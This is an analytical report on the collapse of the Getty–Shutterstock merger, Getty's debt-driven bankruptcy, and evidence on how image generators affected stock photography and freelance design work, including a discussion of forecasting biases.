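### What the merger offered

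Getty and Shutterstock signed their merger agreement on 6 January 2025, according to Shutterstock (2025). The combined company had an estimated value of $3.7 billion, including its debt, and Shutterstock was worth about $1 billion under the deal. For each share, Shutterstock's shareholders could choose $28.85 in cash, about 13.67 Getty shares, or a mix of $9.50 in cash and about 9.17 Getty shares. Getty's shareholders would have owned just under 55% of the combined company.

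The main attraction of the merger was lower costs. The companies expected to save $150 million to $200 million a year within three years, mostly in stock content. Two libraries that license similar pictures from many of the same contributors don't need separate search engines and sales teams. Savings on that scale mattered more to Getty, whose net interest expense was about $131 million in 2024. Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, also presented the merger as a way to keep up with AI companies.

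### The regulators' reviews

The US Department of Justice asked both companies for more information in April 2025 and cleared the merger without conditions in February 2026, according to Shutterstock (2026). By March, the companies still needed approval only in the UK.

According to the CMA's *Getty Images / Shutterstock merger inquiry* page, the British regulator opened its inquiry in August 2025 and raised concerns about both stock and editorial content that October. The companies offered to sell Shutterstock's whole editorial business worldwide, but this did not address the concerns about stock content, so the CMA began an in-depth investigation in November.

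In February 2026 the CMA provisionally dropped its concern about stock content but kept the one about editorial. The companies then offered to sell only Backgrid and Splash, Shutterstock's celebrity-picture businesses, which mainly sell paparazzi photos. The CMA rejected this because Shutterstock also competes with Getty in news and sport. On 15 May it cleared the merger on condition that Shutterstock sell its entire editorial business, as the companies had first proposed.

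Generated images were one of the CMA's reasons for dropping its concern about stock content, so they made the merger easier to approve. The remaining obstacle was news, sport and celebrity pictures, the part of the business that generators threaten least.

### Why Getty withdrew

Getty's board decided on 30 June not to go through with the editorial sale, and Getty formally ended the merger agreement a week later. The agreement didn't oblige Getty to accept the CMA's condition. Peters told investors that meeting the regulator's requirements was no longer in the company's interest because of the uncertainty and cost.

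The condition alone is a weak explanation for the withdrawal. The companies had offered the same sale eight months earlier, and Shutterstock's editorial business was small. The CMA said the search for a buyer was well advanced and most of the merger's expected savings would have remained after the sale. Margot Daly, who led the inquiry, called the withdrawal "ultimately a commercial choice".

The deal had also become less attractive since January 2025. Shutterstock's Content revenue was falling 17% a year, but Getty would still have had to pay Shutterstock's shareholders about $350 million in cash. Getty was short of money after paying one legal judgment, and it had just lost a second case. Getty didn't cite Shutterstock's falling revenue or its own finances as reasons for the merger's failure.

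Shutterstock's shares fell 32% to $9.45 before the market opened on 1 July, and Getty's fell 5.7% to 82 cents, according to Alliance News' *Getty terminates Shutterstock merger over UK competition conditions* (2026). Getty's shares had already fallen from about $2.11 under the terms of the original deal to about 87 cents by the end of June, which reduced the value of the mixed offer from $28.85 per Shutterstock share to roughly $17.50. Shutterstock was trading at only about $13.90, which suggests many investors already doubted the merger would happen.

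Peters put the cost of pursuing the merger at more than $100 million in professional fees and financing. Part of that was interest on $628.4 million in 10.5% notes, which Getty had issued in October 2025 to pay for the merger and refinance Shutterstock's debt. The money had to stay in escrow, held by a third party, until the deal closed, so Getty couldn't use it. The interest came to about $5.5 million a month, partly offset by what the escrow account earned. Getty repaid the notes in July 2026.

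### Where Getty's debt came from

Getty was heavily in debt before AI models could generate usable pictures. The private equity firm Hellman & Friedman bought it for $2.4 billion in 2008, and Carlyle, another private equity firm, bought it for $3.3 billion in 2012. In such buyouts the buyer borrows much of the price, and the acquired company has to repay the loans. The Getty family took back control in 2018 with help from Koch, the American industrial group. GlobalCapital's *Getty Images dusts off full refi after family takes back control* reported that Koch's investment arm was willing to put in $500 million of preferred equity, and that Getty then refinanced its debts. Its main credit agreement dates from February 2019.

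By 2026 this debt was expensive. The table applies the interest rates that Getty gave investors in August to the amounts in its bankruptcy filing, as reported by Rijo. The euro loan is converted at June's exchange rate.

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured notes due 2030 | $539.9 million | 11.25% | $60.7 million |
| Euro term loan | $470.5 million | 8.31% | $39.1 million |
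| Unsecured notes due 2028 | $264.7 million | 14% | $37.1 million |
| Credit line | $150.0 million | 7.76% | $11.6 million |
| Dollar term loan | $40.1 million | 11.25% | $4.5 million |
| Unsecured notes due 2027 | $5.3 million | 9.75% | $0.5 million |
| Total | about $1.47 billion | | about $154 million |

Getty Images (2026) reported adjusted EBITDA of $320.9 million for 2025. This is profit before interest, tax and the gradual write-off of past spending, and it excludes costs the company considers unusual. After spending on equipment and software, $261.3 million remained. Interest of $154 million would take almost three-fifths of that, before tax, legal judgments or any loan repayments.

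A refinancing in October 2025 made things worse by adding about $12.5 million a year to Getty's interest costs. Holders of $294.7 million of unsecured notes agreed to wait an extra year for repayment, until March 2028, in exchange for 14% interest instead of 9.75%.

Getty lost $206.2 million in 2025 despite record revenue, after a profit of $39.5 million in 2024. The biggest reason was a $115.0 million increase in currency losses, because a rise in the euro made its euro loan larger in dollars. Losses on litigation rose by about $80.0 million, merger costs by $41.9 million and interest by $24.7 million. The currency loss took no cash out of the company that year, but Getty had paid or would have to pay the other costs.

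### Two judgments over share warrants

The litigation was over stock warrants and had nothing to do with AI. When Getty went public in 2022 by merging with a listed shell company, it took on the shell's warrants, which gave their holders the right to buy Getty shares at $11.50 each. That August the share price briefly rose above $30. Some holders tried to use their warrants, but Getty refused, arguing that it hadn't yet registered the new shares with the US regulator.

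In October 2023 a federal judge in New York ordered Getty to pay three investment funds about $88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty Images Warrant Holders Win $88 Million in SPAC Deal Fight* (2023). The award was about $17 or $18 per warrant, plus 9% annual interest. Getty lost its appeal in January 2026 by two votes to one, and in April the appeals court refused to rehear the case, according to Getty Images' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). With interest, Getty paid $110.9 million, of which insurers covered $31.5 million.

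On 9 June a state court in New York ruled for another group of warrant holders, who were seeking $67.8 million plus interest, according to Getty Images' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) from that month. If this court also set interest at 9%, four years' interest would bring the total to about $92 million. At the end of June Getty had only $81.6 million available, including the unused part of its credit line.

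### How the cash ran out

Getty's cash and unused credit fell by $158.6 million in the first half of 2026, from $240.2 million at the end of 2025. Four payments explain nearly all of the drop, according to figures from Getty Images (2026) and its August call with investors.

| Payment, April–June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| First warrant judgment, less insurance | $79.4 million |
| Interest on the merger notes | $37.4 million |
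| Required repayment of unsecured notes | $30.0 million |
| Repayment of the euro loan | $6.3 million |
| Total | $153.1 million |

Lost sales caused none of these payments, though stronger sales would have brought in more cash to cover them. Without the judgment and the merger costs, Getty's free cash flow for the quarter would have been −$4.5 million. That is after $43.0 million of interest on its other debts, so the business brought in about $38 million before interest, all of which went to lenders.

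In August Getty warned of substantial doubt about whether it could continue as a going concern. Interest on its unsecured notes came due on 1 September, and Getty chose to use a 30-day grace period while it discussed a rescue with its majority shareholders, according to Octus' *Getty Images Elects to Rely on 30-Day Grace Periods*. Half a year's interest on those notes is about $19 million.

### The Chapter 11 plan

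Getty filed for bankruptcy on 21 October 2026 under Chapter 11 of US law, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises a deal with its creditors. Getty had agreed the deal in advance, known as a prepackaged plan. The filing covered only seven US companies in the group and excluded the foreign subsidiaries, which bring in about 44% of revenue.

The plan would remove more than $500 million of Getty's roughly $1.46 billion of debt and cancel all 421 million existing shares without paying their owners anything. The Getty family and Koch would invest up to $533 million and own the whole company, according to Getty Images' *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026). Retiring the $270 million of unsecured notes alone would save almost $38 million a year in interest. The secured lenders also agreed to lower their rates and wait longer for repayment.

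Debt would fall from about 4.5 times Getty's 2025 adjusted EBITDA to 3 times or less. That is still a lot for a company whose cheaper brand is losing customers, but lower interest payments should leave Getty with money to spend on the business.

Creditors had until 30 November to vote, and the Delaware court will consider the plan on 14 December. A group of creditors accepts the plan if those in favour make up more than half of the creditors who vote and hold at least two-thirds of those creditors' debt. Holders of 83.5% of the unsecured notes, about 89% of the secured notes and term loans, and all of the credit line had already agreed to support the plan, so a rejection would be surprising.

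The new owners' investment is some evidence that the business is sound, because they know it better than outsiders do. But they also had an earlier investment and a family name to protect, so they may have been willing to pay more than an outsider would.

If the plan takes effect, Getty will stop publishing quarterly accounts, which are the best public record of how editorial pictures and large contracts are selling.

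### Would Getty have failed without AI?

News reports disagreed about how much AI mattered. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Getty Images Files For US Bankruptcy, Advances Restructuring Plan* (2026), said the merger had collapsed under heavy debt and growing competition from AI images. Stout's *Getty Images Chapter 11* (2026) blamed debt and the failed merger, and treated AI as a lesser problem that was eroding the cheap end of the market. The figures support Stout. The CMA's condition concerned editorial pictures, and the debt predated AI image generators by years.

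AI reduced Getty's income, though by an uncertain amount. Peters said that revenue from corporate and media customers, who supply 75% of the total, was still growing. The declines came from iStock and advertising agencies, whose spending fell 13% in a year. He attributed the agencies' decline to long-term pressure on the industry, mergers between agencies, and a business model that rewards them for making pictures in-house, including with AI. Agencies can bill clients for their own work but have to pay Getty for stock photos.

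The $40 million fall in Getty's creative revenue, from $596.9 million in 2021 to $556.9 million in 2025, is a rough upper limit on the damage. Getty keeps about 70 cents of each dollar after royalties and other direct costs, so the fall cost it about $28 million a year, less than a fifth of its $154 million interest bill.

That comparison assumes that creative sales would otherwise have stayed flat. If they had grown 3% a year instead, Getty would have sold about $115 million more in 2025 and kept about $81 million of it. If the gap had opened steadily from 2023, the extra income over three years would have been around $160 million, about as much as the cash and credit Getty lost in the first half of 2026.

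On those assumptions, Getty could probably have got through 2026. But they treat every lost sale as a result of AI, including those that went to Adobe and Canva, and 3% growth is optimistic for a business that already faced free libraries and falling prices. Getty would also still have owed the second warrant judgment and had to repay or refinance the unsecured notes by March 2028.

AI may also have hurt Getty indirectly. Lenders who expected generators to take its customers would have wanted higher interest, and some of the merger's costs could be attributed to AI because the merger was partly a response to it. Both effects are hard to measure, since Getty's debts and the pending warrant cases were reason enough for lenders to ask for 14% interest, and the promised savings would have justified a merger even without generators.

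Removing the debt changes the outcome much more clearly. Without loans, Getty would have had about $261 million left in 2025, before tax and after spending on equipment and software. That would have covered both warrant judgments and most of the merger costs.

### Shutterstock's losses with less debt

Shutterstock's sales fell much faster than Getty's, but Shutterstock had far less debt. The notes that Getty sold for the merger had to cover the fees, Shutterstock's existing debt and about $350 million in cash for Shutterstock's shareholders, which left at most about $280 million for the debt.

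| April–June 2026 | Getty Images | Shutterstock |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $229.1 million | $221.8 million |
| Change from a year earlier | −2.5% | −17% |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $62.3 million | $65.1 million |
| Change from a year earlier | −8.4% | −21% |
| Debt, without the merger notes | $1.44 billion | about $280 million or less |

Getty and Shutterstock earned nearly the same amount that quarter, and Getty went bankrupt even though its sales were steadier. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Shutterstock had no warrant judgments to pay, but the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI caused Getty's bankruptcy.

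Shutterstock's falling sales also led it to write down its goodwill by $173.7 million in the second quarter of 2026 and by another $203.3 million in the third. Goodwill is the amount a company has paid for other businesses beyond the value of their separate assets, and Shutterstock had built up a lot of it by buying companies such as Pond5 and Envato. When a business is worth less than its value in the accounts, its owner has to reduce that value and record a loss. Without the second-quarter write-down, Shutterstock would have made a profit of about $7.5 million that quarter instead of losing $155.9 million.

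A write-down uses no cash, and it doesn't show why the value fell. Weaker sales were presumably one reason, and the end of the merger was probably another, because Getty's offer had been supporting Shutterstock's share price. At $9.45 a share, Shutterstock was worth about $350 million, slightly less than the cash part of Getty's mixed offer.

Lower costs kept Shutterstock profitable before the write-downs. Its revenue was $45.2 million lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, but its costs, measured as revenue minus adjusted EBITDA, fell by $28.1 million, or 15%. Part of the drop in costs was automatic, since fewer downloads mean lower royalties. The rest came from spending less on things such as marketing and product development.

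On 13 July, six days after Getty ended the merger, Shutterstock (2026) announced a change of leadership. It has since replaced its chief executive and finance chief. In August the company cancelled its call with investors and stopped giving forecasts for 2026 because it was about to announce a new strategy.

Revenue fell to $173.9 million in the third quarter. If costs had stayed at the second quarter's level, adjusted EBITDA would have dropped from $65.1 million to about $17 million. Shutterstock's low debt gives its new managers more time than Getty had, but they will have to keep cutting costs unless sales stop falling.

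## What the case shows about forecasting AI's effects on work

In February 2024, about 18 months after image generators reached the public, Shutterstock published financial targets for 2027. Few predictions about AI and creative work give both a figure and a date, so these are unusually easy to check. One looked almost exactly right for two years, but Shutterstock is now far behind all of them.

### Shutterstock's targets for 2027

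Shutterstock expected revenue to reach $1.2 billion in 2027, up from $874.6 million in 2023. It planned for annual growth of 7% in Content revenue and 22% in Data, Distribution, and Services revenue, which includes training licences. The table shows the revenue those rates imply, in millions of dollars.

| | 2023 | 2025, if on target | 2025, actual | Year to September 2026 | 2027 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
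| Content | 737 | 844 | 787 | 692 | 966 |
| Data, Distribution, and Services | 137 | 204 | 203 | 124 | 304 |
| Total | 875 | 1,048 | 990 | 815 | 1,200 |

The two lines add up to a little more than $1.2 billion in 2027, presumably because Shutterstock rounded its targets.

In 2025 the data line earned within about $1 million of the figure its target implied, so the forecast would have looked accurate that December. But the line's total for the four quarters through September 2026 was lower than its 2023 total.

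Shutterstock's chief executive had a separate target of $250 million from AI licensing alone by 2027, up from $104 million in 2023, according to Sherwood News' *AI deals to make up a third of Shutterstock's current revenue*. If GIPHY and the studios still earn about $33 million a year, AI licences brought in about $170 million in 2025, ahead of schedule, but about $91 million in the year to September 2026.

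The Content target was doubtful from the start. Shutterstock promised 7% annual growth in the same announcement that reported Content revenue had fallen 7% in 2023, and 10% in the last quarter of that year. Meeting the target required an immediate turnaround, which didn't happen. Shutterstock bought Envato five months after the announcement, but Content still missed its target path in 2024 and 2025.

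To reach its target of $1.2 billion in revenue in 2027, Shutterstock would have to average $300 million a quarter, 73% more than in the third quarter of 2026. It also aimed for EBITDA of $350 million, but its adjusted EBITDA for the latest four quarters was about $196 million.

Companies publish long-range targets partly to attract investors, so these were not neutral forecasts. Shutterstock was more cautious about the year ahead. It expected 2024 revenue to stay at about $875 million, and actual revenue was $935.3 million, helped by Envato. Analysts' short-range forecasts were also accurate. MarketBeat's *Shutterstock Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025) shows that they expected $255.6 million for that quarter, within 2% of the actual $260.1 million. In the next quarter, revenue was 12% lower than a year earlier.

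### Predictions about designers and photographers

Predictions about people's work are harder to score. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (September 2022) predicted that companies would hire fewer graphic designers for simple tasks, citing the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which was already using AI to make product advertisements. Most later research on freelance designers supports the direction of this prediction, but the paper gave no figure or date, so a fall in hiring of either 2% or 50% would count as a success.

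Researchers have also scored whole occupations by their exposure to AI. To build one widely used index, Edward Felten and colleagues asked online workers how well AI could help with 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension. They combined the answers with a US government database of the abilities each occupation needs. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) used this index in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, their study of freelance jobs, but noted that it measured exposure to language models, not image generators. Writers and engineers score high on the index.

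A score for image generators might not have identified stock photographers as vulnerable either, because these scores are built from what workers do. A stock photographer finds a model, books a room, sets up lights, takes the picture and edits it. AI can do little of this except the editing, so a task-based score would tend to rate photography as safe. But a hospital that needs a picture of a nurse wants only the picture, which a generator can supply without any of those steps. Graphic designers do most of their work on a computer, so a task-based score suits them better, but it still doesn't show whether AI will help or replace them, because the index counts both as exposure.

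Official employment projections can't be checked against outcomes yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects ten years ahead, so the projections it published in 2022 and 2023 run to 2031 and 2032. The Bureau also groups stock photographers with people who photograph weddings, schools and news. Since Getty's average creator earned about $380 in 2024, stock sales could collapse with little effect on the number of people who call themselves photographers.

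Some other forecasts will soon reach their target dates. In *The Silent Collapse*, CEPIC, the picture agencies' trade body, cites an estimate that AI puts 21% of revenue in audiovisual production at risk by 2028. "At risk" is vague, but the estimate has a date and a percentage.

### How Shutterstock reached record revenue in 2025

Shutterstock's revenue rose by $54.7 million in 2025, to a record $989.9 million. The data line grew by $28.0 million, about half of the increase. Content accounted for the rest, but only because of Envato. In the first half of 2025, Content revenue was about $60 million higher than a year earlier, when Shutterstock didn't yet own Envato. In the second half it was about $33 million lower.

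Shutterstock also reported subscriber revenue as if it had owned Envato throughout both years, and that figure fell 5%, from $452.6 million to $429.8 million. If all Content revenue had fallen at the same rate, it would have dropped by about $42 million. That is more than the data line gained, so without the purchase, total revenue would have been slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024.

Shutterstock had also reported record revenue in 2023, for similar reasons. Its data line brought in about $99 million more than in 2022, partly because the company bought GIPHY in 2023, while Content revenue fell by about $52 million. The underlying drop in Content was probably larger, because Shutterstock bought Pond5 in May 2022 and 2023 was the first year to include a full twelve months of its footage sales.

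Both sources of growth ran out in 2025, when Envato stopped inflating the year-over-year comparison in the third quarter and the data line began to shrink in the fourth. Total revenue then fell 12%, 18%, 17% and 33% in successive quarters. The 33% fall overstates the loss of picture buyers, which the record year had hidden, because $50 million of the $86 million drop came from the data line.

Shutterstock's announcement of its record year mentioned both Envato and "continued challenges in our Content business". But a forecaster who followed only total revenue would have seen three years of growth and then a sudden collapse, even though sales to ordinary customers had been falling for much of that time.

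### Which figures moved first

Contributors, customers, downloads, revenue and share prices didn't all fall together.

| Indicator | First clear fall | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors' pay for the cheapest downloads | June 2020 | Up to 74% |
| Sales of pictures made without AI, at one marketplace | After December 2022 | About 30% |
| Shutterstock subscribers | 2023 | 11% |
| Shutterstock paid downloads | 2023 | 12% |
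| Shutterstock Content revenue | 2023 | 7% |
| Shutterstock total revenue | October–December 2025 | 12% |
| Shutterstock market value | November 2025 to June 2026 | About 38% |

Contributors' pay fell first, but Shutterstock cut it two years before image generators became widely available, so the early drop was not a warning about AI. Sales of pictures made without AI are a better early sign. They fell at the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied while total sales there were rising, so the company's revenue wouldn't have shown the decline.

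A drop in new customers probably came next. Shutterstock blamed the 2023 fall in Content revenue mainly on weak customer acquisition, and gave the same explanation in 2025 and 2026. A subscription business can sign up fewer new customers for some time before revenue drops much, because existing subscribers keep paying. Shutterstock's annual figures can't show whether downloads or revenue fell first in 2023.

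The order was different in 2025. In the third quarter, Shutterstock had 4% fewer subscribers than a year earlier and Content revenue was down 5%, but paid downloads were flat. Downloads then dropped 14% in the fourth quarter. Envato's unlimited plans may explain the delay, since subscribers can download more files without paying more. Downloads were a useful early indicator in 2023, but the purchase of Envato made them less useful.

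Share prices were of little help. StockStory's *Shutterstock (NYSE:SSTK) Exceeds Q3 Expectations, Stock Soars* (2025) reported a jump after those same third-quarter results, when the company was worth about $770 million. On 5 June 2026 the shares closed at $12.96, valuing the company at roughly $477 million. Throughout, the price reflected both the state of the business and the chances that Getty's takeover would go through.

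Employment figures are the last to change and may never show the loss. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study of payroll records in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other groups after ChatGPT's release. But stock contributors aren't on anyone's payroll, so the figures don't record a lost job when a photographer's royalties halve or when a photographer stops uploading.

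Shutterstock is cutting costs quickly. In August 2026 it said it had made cuts worth more than $70 million a year over the previous 18 months and planned another $60 million by the end of the year. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were 30% lower than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. These totals include marketing and royalties as well as salaries, so they don't show how many employees lost their jobs.

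### Freelance job sites after image generators

Small companies use sites such as Upwork to hire designers for logos, banners and product pictures. Three research teams measured what happened to this work when image generators arrived, and they got very different answers.

| Study | What it counted | Change in image work |
|---|---|---|
| Hui, Reshef and Zhou | Contracts and earnings of each freelancer on Upwork | −2% contracts, −5% earnings |
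| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts on a large unnamed site | −17% |
| Liu and colleagues | Job posts on Upwork | −0.2% |

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou used difference-in-differences, the method in Goldberg and Lam's marketplace study, to compare freelancers in occupations that the new tools could affect, such as graphic design, with freelancers in others, such as data entry. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* summarises their results. Contracts and earnings fell about as much after the image tools came out as after ChatGPT did, and the falls were still growing six to eight months later.

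Freelancers with the best records lost more than others in the same occupation. Hui and his co-authors think this may be because a less experienced designer using a generator can now nearly match the quality of a top one, so clients have less reason to pay extra. Stock libraries have a similar problem with premium pictures, although Getty's expensive products have held up well so far.

Demirci and colleagues measured demand more directly by counting more than 1.2 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Posts for graphic design fell by about 18% and posts for 3D modelling by about 16%, relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. When they used only data from before ChatGPT's release, to separate its effect from that of image generators, the overall fall was 13%.

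Liu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found almost no change in image-related job posts after the first public image generator came out, and a fall of about 5% after ChatGPT. They suggested that image tools weren't yet powerful enough to affect a wide range of jobs. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of freelancers in Kenya, treats the conflict between this result and the one from Hui's team as a sign that such effects are hard to measure in detail.

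Part of the disagreement may come from how Demirci and colleagues averaged their data. Their main estimate gives each country and each type of job equal weight, so audio work, with about 1% of posts, counts as much as data entry, with about 8%. Across the whole site, image jobs rose from 27.6% of posts before the generators to 30.2% afterwards, while the comparison jobs rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. Image work did lose ground in the average country, but across the site both shares grew by about a tenth, and image jobs fell only about 1% relative to the comparison jobs.

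The estimate also depends on the statistical method. Demirci and colleagues tried other methods, which gave an overall fall of 10% to 16%, and one of them showed almost no effect on 3D modelling. A small fall in 2022 and 2023 is therefore more believable than a large one.

Later studies suggest a bigger change, though none isolates image work. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses spending records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. Among firms that had bought freelance work in early 2022, the share of spending that went to freelance sites fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the firms that paid for freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on it three years later.

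Some of that fall would have happened anyway. Stevens included only firms that were already buying freelance work in 2022, and some of them would have finished their projects and stopped. Firms that started buying later weren't in the sample to replace them. He also estimated that firms most dependent on freelancers spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance sites, and that the next group spent 30 cents. These figures leave out the time employees spent writing prompts and checking results, so they overstate the savings.

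Freelancers who still get work may be doing bigger jobs. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed-price budgets on Upwork were about 52% higher for AI-related jobs than for others in the same category and month. AI-related jobs also combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe AI creates better work. Clients who mention AI may also have larger projects to begin with.

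Average pay can rise while total pay falls. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, the published version of the Demirci study, reports that the remaining jobs in writing and coding were more complex and better paid. That could happen even if no client raised a budget. Suppose a site has ten logo jobs at $50 each and ten campaign jobs at $300. The average job pays $175. If clients generate eight of the logos themselves, the average rises to about $258, but designers' total pay falls from $3,500 to $3,100.

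Designers can use the tools and still lose work to them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used AI, and seven said it was replacing work. One designer said AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. A small interview study can't measure lost income, but it suggests that learning to use AI doesn't protect a designer whose clients can use it too.

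### What made stock pictures easy to replace

Five conditions left this market exposed to generative models. The product is a digital file, so a model can produce all of it. Much of it is generic, so a buyer who needs a picture of a nurse can use any convincing one. Buyers can easily judge an image or clip by looking at it, and they can make one without help, often in software they already pay for. Contractors make most of the product, so the libraries can sell less without dismissing anyone or paying redundancy.

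Editorial pictures fail the second and third conditions because they have to record a real event and a publisher can't tell whether they do just by looking.

Since the conditions come from stock photography, it's no surprise that they fit it. Translation and commissioned illustration are better tests.

| | Stock pictures | Translation | Commissioned illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
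| Generic | Much of it | Everyday texts | Less often |
| Cheap for the buyer to check | Yes | Often not | Yes, for a single picture |
| Buyer can generate it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Made by contractors | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

Translation wasn't much safer from AI than stock pictures, even though a client who can't read Portuguese can't tell whether a Portuguese translation is right. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Ole Teutloff and colleagues, who found significant falls in freelance demand for writing and translation, with the sharpest in short jobs. Stevens puts those falls at 20% to 50%. Many clients apparently accept some risk of error when little depends on the text, such as a product description or an email. How easily clients can check the work may therefore matter less than how much harm a mistake would do.

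Translation also shows that dating AI's effects from the release of a single tool can be misleading. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their study because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it. A forecaster who began tracking translators' work when ChatGPT came out would have missed years of decline.

Commissioned illustration is less often generic, since a publisher usually wants particular characters in a particular style. The conditions therefore suggest losses in simple single pictures and more protection for long projects. Kim and colleagues' comparison of comic artists with illustrators on Pixiv is consistent with this. In a Society of Authors survey cited by CEPIC, 26% of illustrators reported having lost work to AI by early 2024, and 37% reported having lost income. Illustrators who had lost work were probably more likely to answer, and CEPIC represents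 agencies with an interest in the result.

None of the five conditions accounts for new customers, such as those who placed orders on Mihuashi after prices fell. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying where prices will fall than for predicting total income.

### Two explanations for the pace

Slow improvement in AI may leave demand for a kind of work little changed for years and then cause it to collapse. A generated picture is useless for a given job until it is good enough, and then many buyers may switch within a few months.

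Shutterstock's total revenue looks like a long calm before a sudden fall, mostly because Envato and the data deals covered the decline in Content. Paid downloads, however, fell 4% in 2022, 12% in 2023 (the first full year with public image generators) and 15% in the year to September 2026. The last figure includes Envato, so it isn't strictly comparable, but the download figures don't suggest the same pattern.

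The decline in Content revenue has sped up. At the latest rate of 19% a year, revenue would halve in a little over three years, which is fast for an established business. Generators may not have caused all of the acceleration.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than AI's abilities will. On their view, those effects depend mainly on how fast buyers change their contracts, software and habits.

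This better explains who left Shutterstock. Sales to occasional buyers, who had no contract to wait out, fell much faster than sales to subscribers. Getty's larger customers have mostly stayed. In the third quarter of 2025, Getty's annual subscription revenue grew 11.2% and its total revenue fell only 0.2%, according to Subscription Insider's *Getty Images Q3* (2025). Adobe's success with Firefly also fits, since designers could use it inside Photoshop and had to change very little about how they worked.

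Quality still mattered, though, since most of the UK stock customers who had tried generators preferred stock material. Buyers who are waiting for better pictures need AI to improve, and reorganising their companies would not change that.

The two explanations may also describe different stages of the same change. Large customers renew contracts on fixed dates and tend to switch suppliers all at once, so organisational delay can itself produce a late, sudden fall. The firms in Stevens' study kept increasing their spending on freelance sites until mid-2024 and have cut it every quarter since. That delay of nearly two years could mean that the tools weren't good enough before, or that companies took that long to change how they worked.

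The best remaining test is Getty's Premium Access, which had lost almost no revenue from existing subscribers by mid-2026. A steady decline in that revenue would fit gradual organisational change, while a sharp drop after a big improvement in image models would suggest that image quality had been the obstacle. But Getty may stop publishing the figures after its bankruptcy.

### The bias in choosing a market that shrank

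Stock photography attracts attention as a case of AI and work partly because sales have fallen so much, so it is a poor guide to how often such falls happen. Suppose 20 kinds of work met all five conditions in 2022, and six have since shrunk by a tenth or more. Someone who studied only one of those six could conclude that the conditions lead to decline, when such a decline followed in only 30% of cases.

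The same bias affects evidence from within the industry. Most of that evidence comes from Shutterstock because it publishes detailed quarterly accounts, but Adobe and Canva were gaining ground at the same time. A researcher with Adobe's accounts instead of Shutterstock's might have concluded that AI had helped the stock business.

Results from freelance sites are also hard to apply to teams and companies because, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out, the sites cover a small part of the labour market and mostly involve short contracts with individuals. Stock libraries are even further from ordinary employment, since nobody hires the photographer. An employed designer makes images but also attends meetings, talks to clients and answers for the result, so a generator replaces only part of the job.

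A fairer test would choose the markets before anyone knows the outcome. Stock music and recorded voice-overs now meet most of the five conditions. A forecaster could write down today how far sales and makers' incomes in these markets will fall by 2028. For comparison, the forecast could include several markets that don't meet the conditions.
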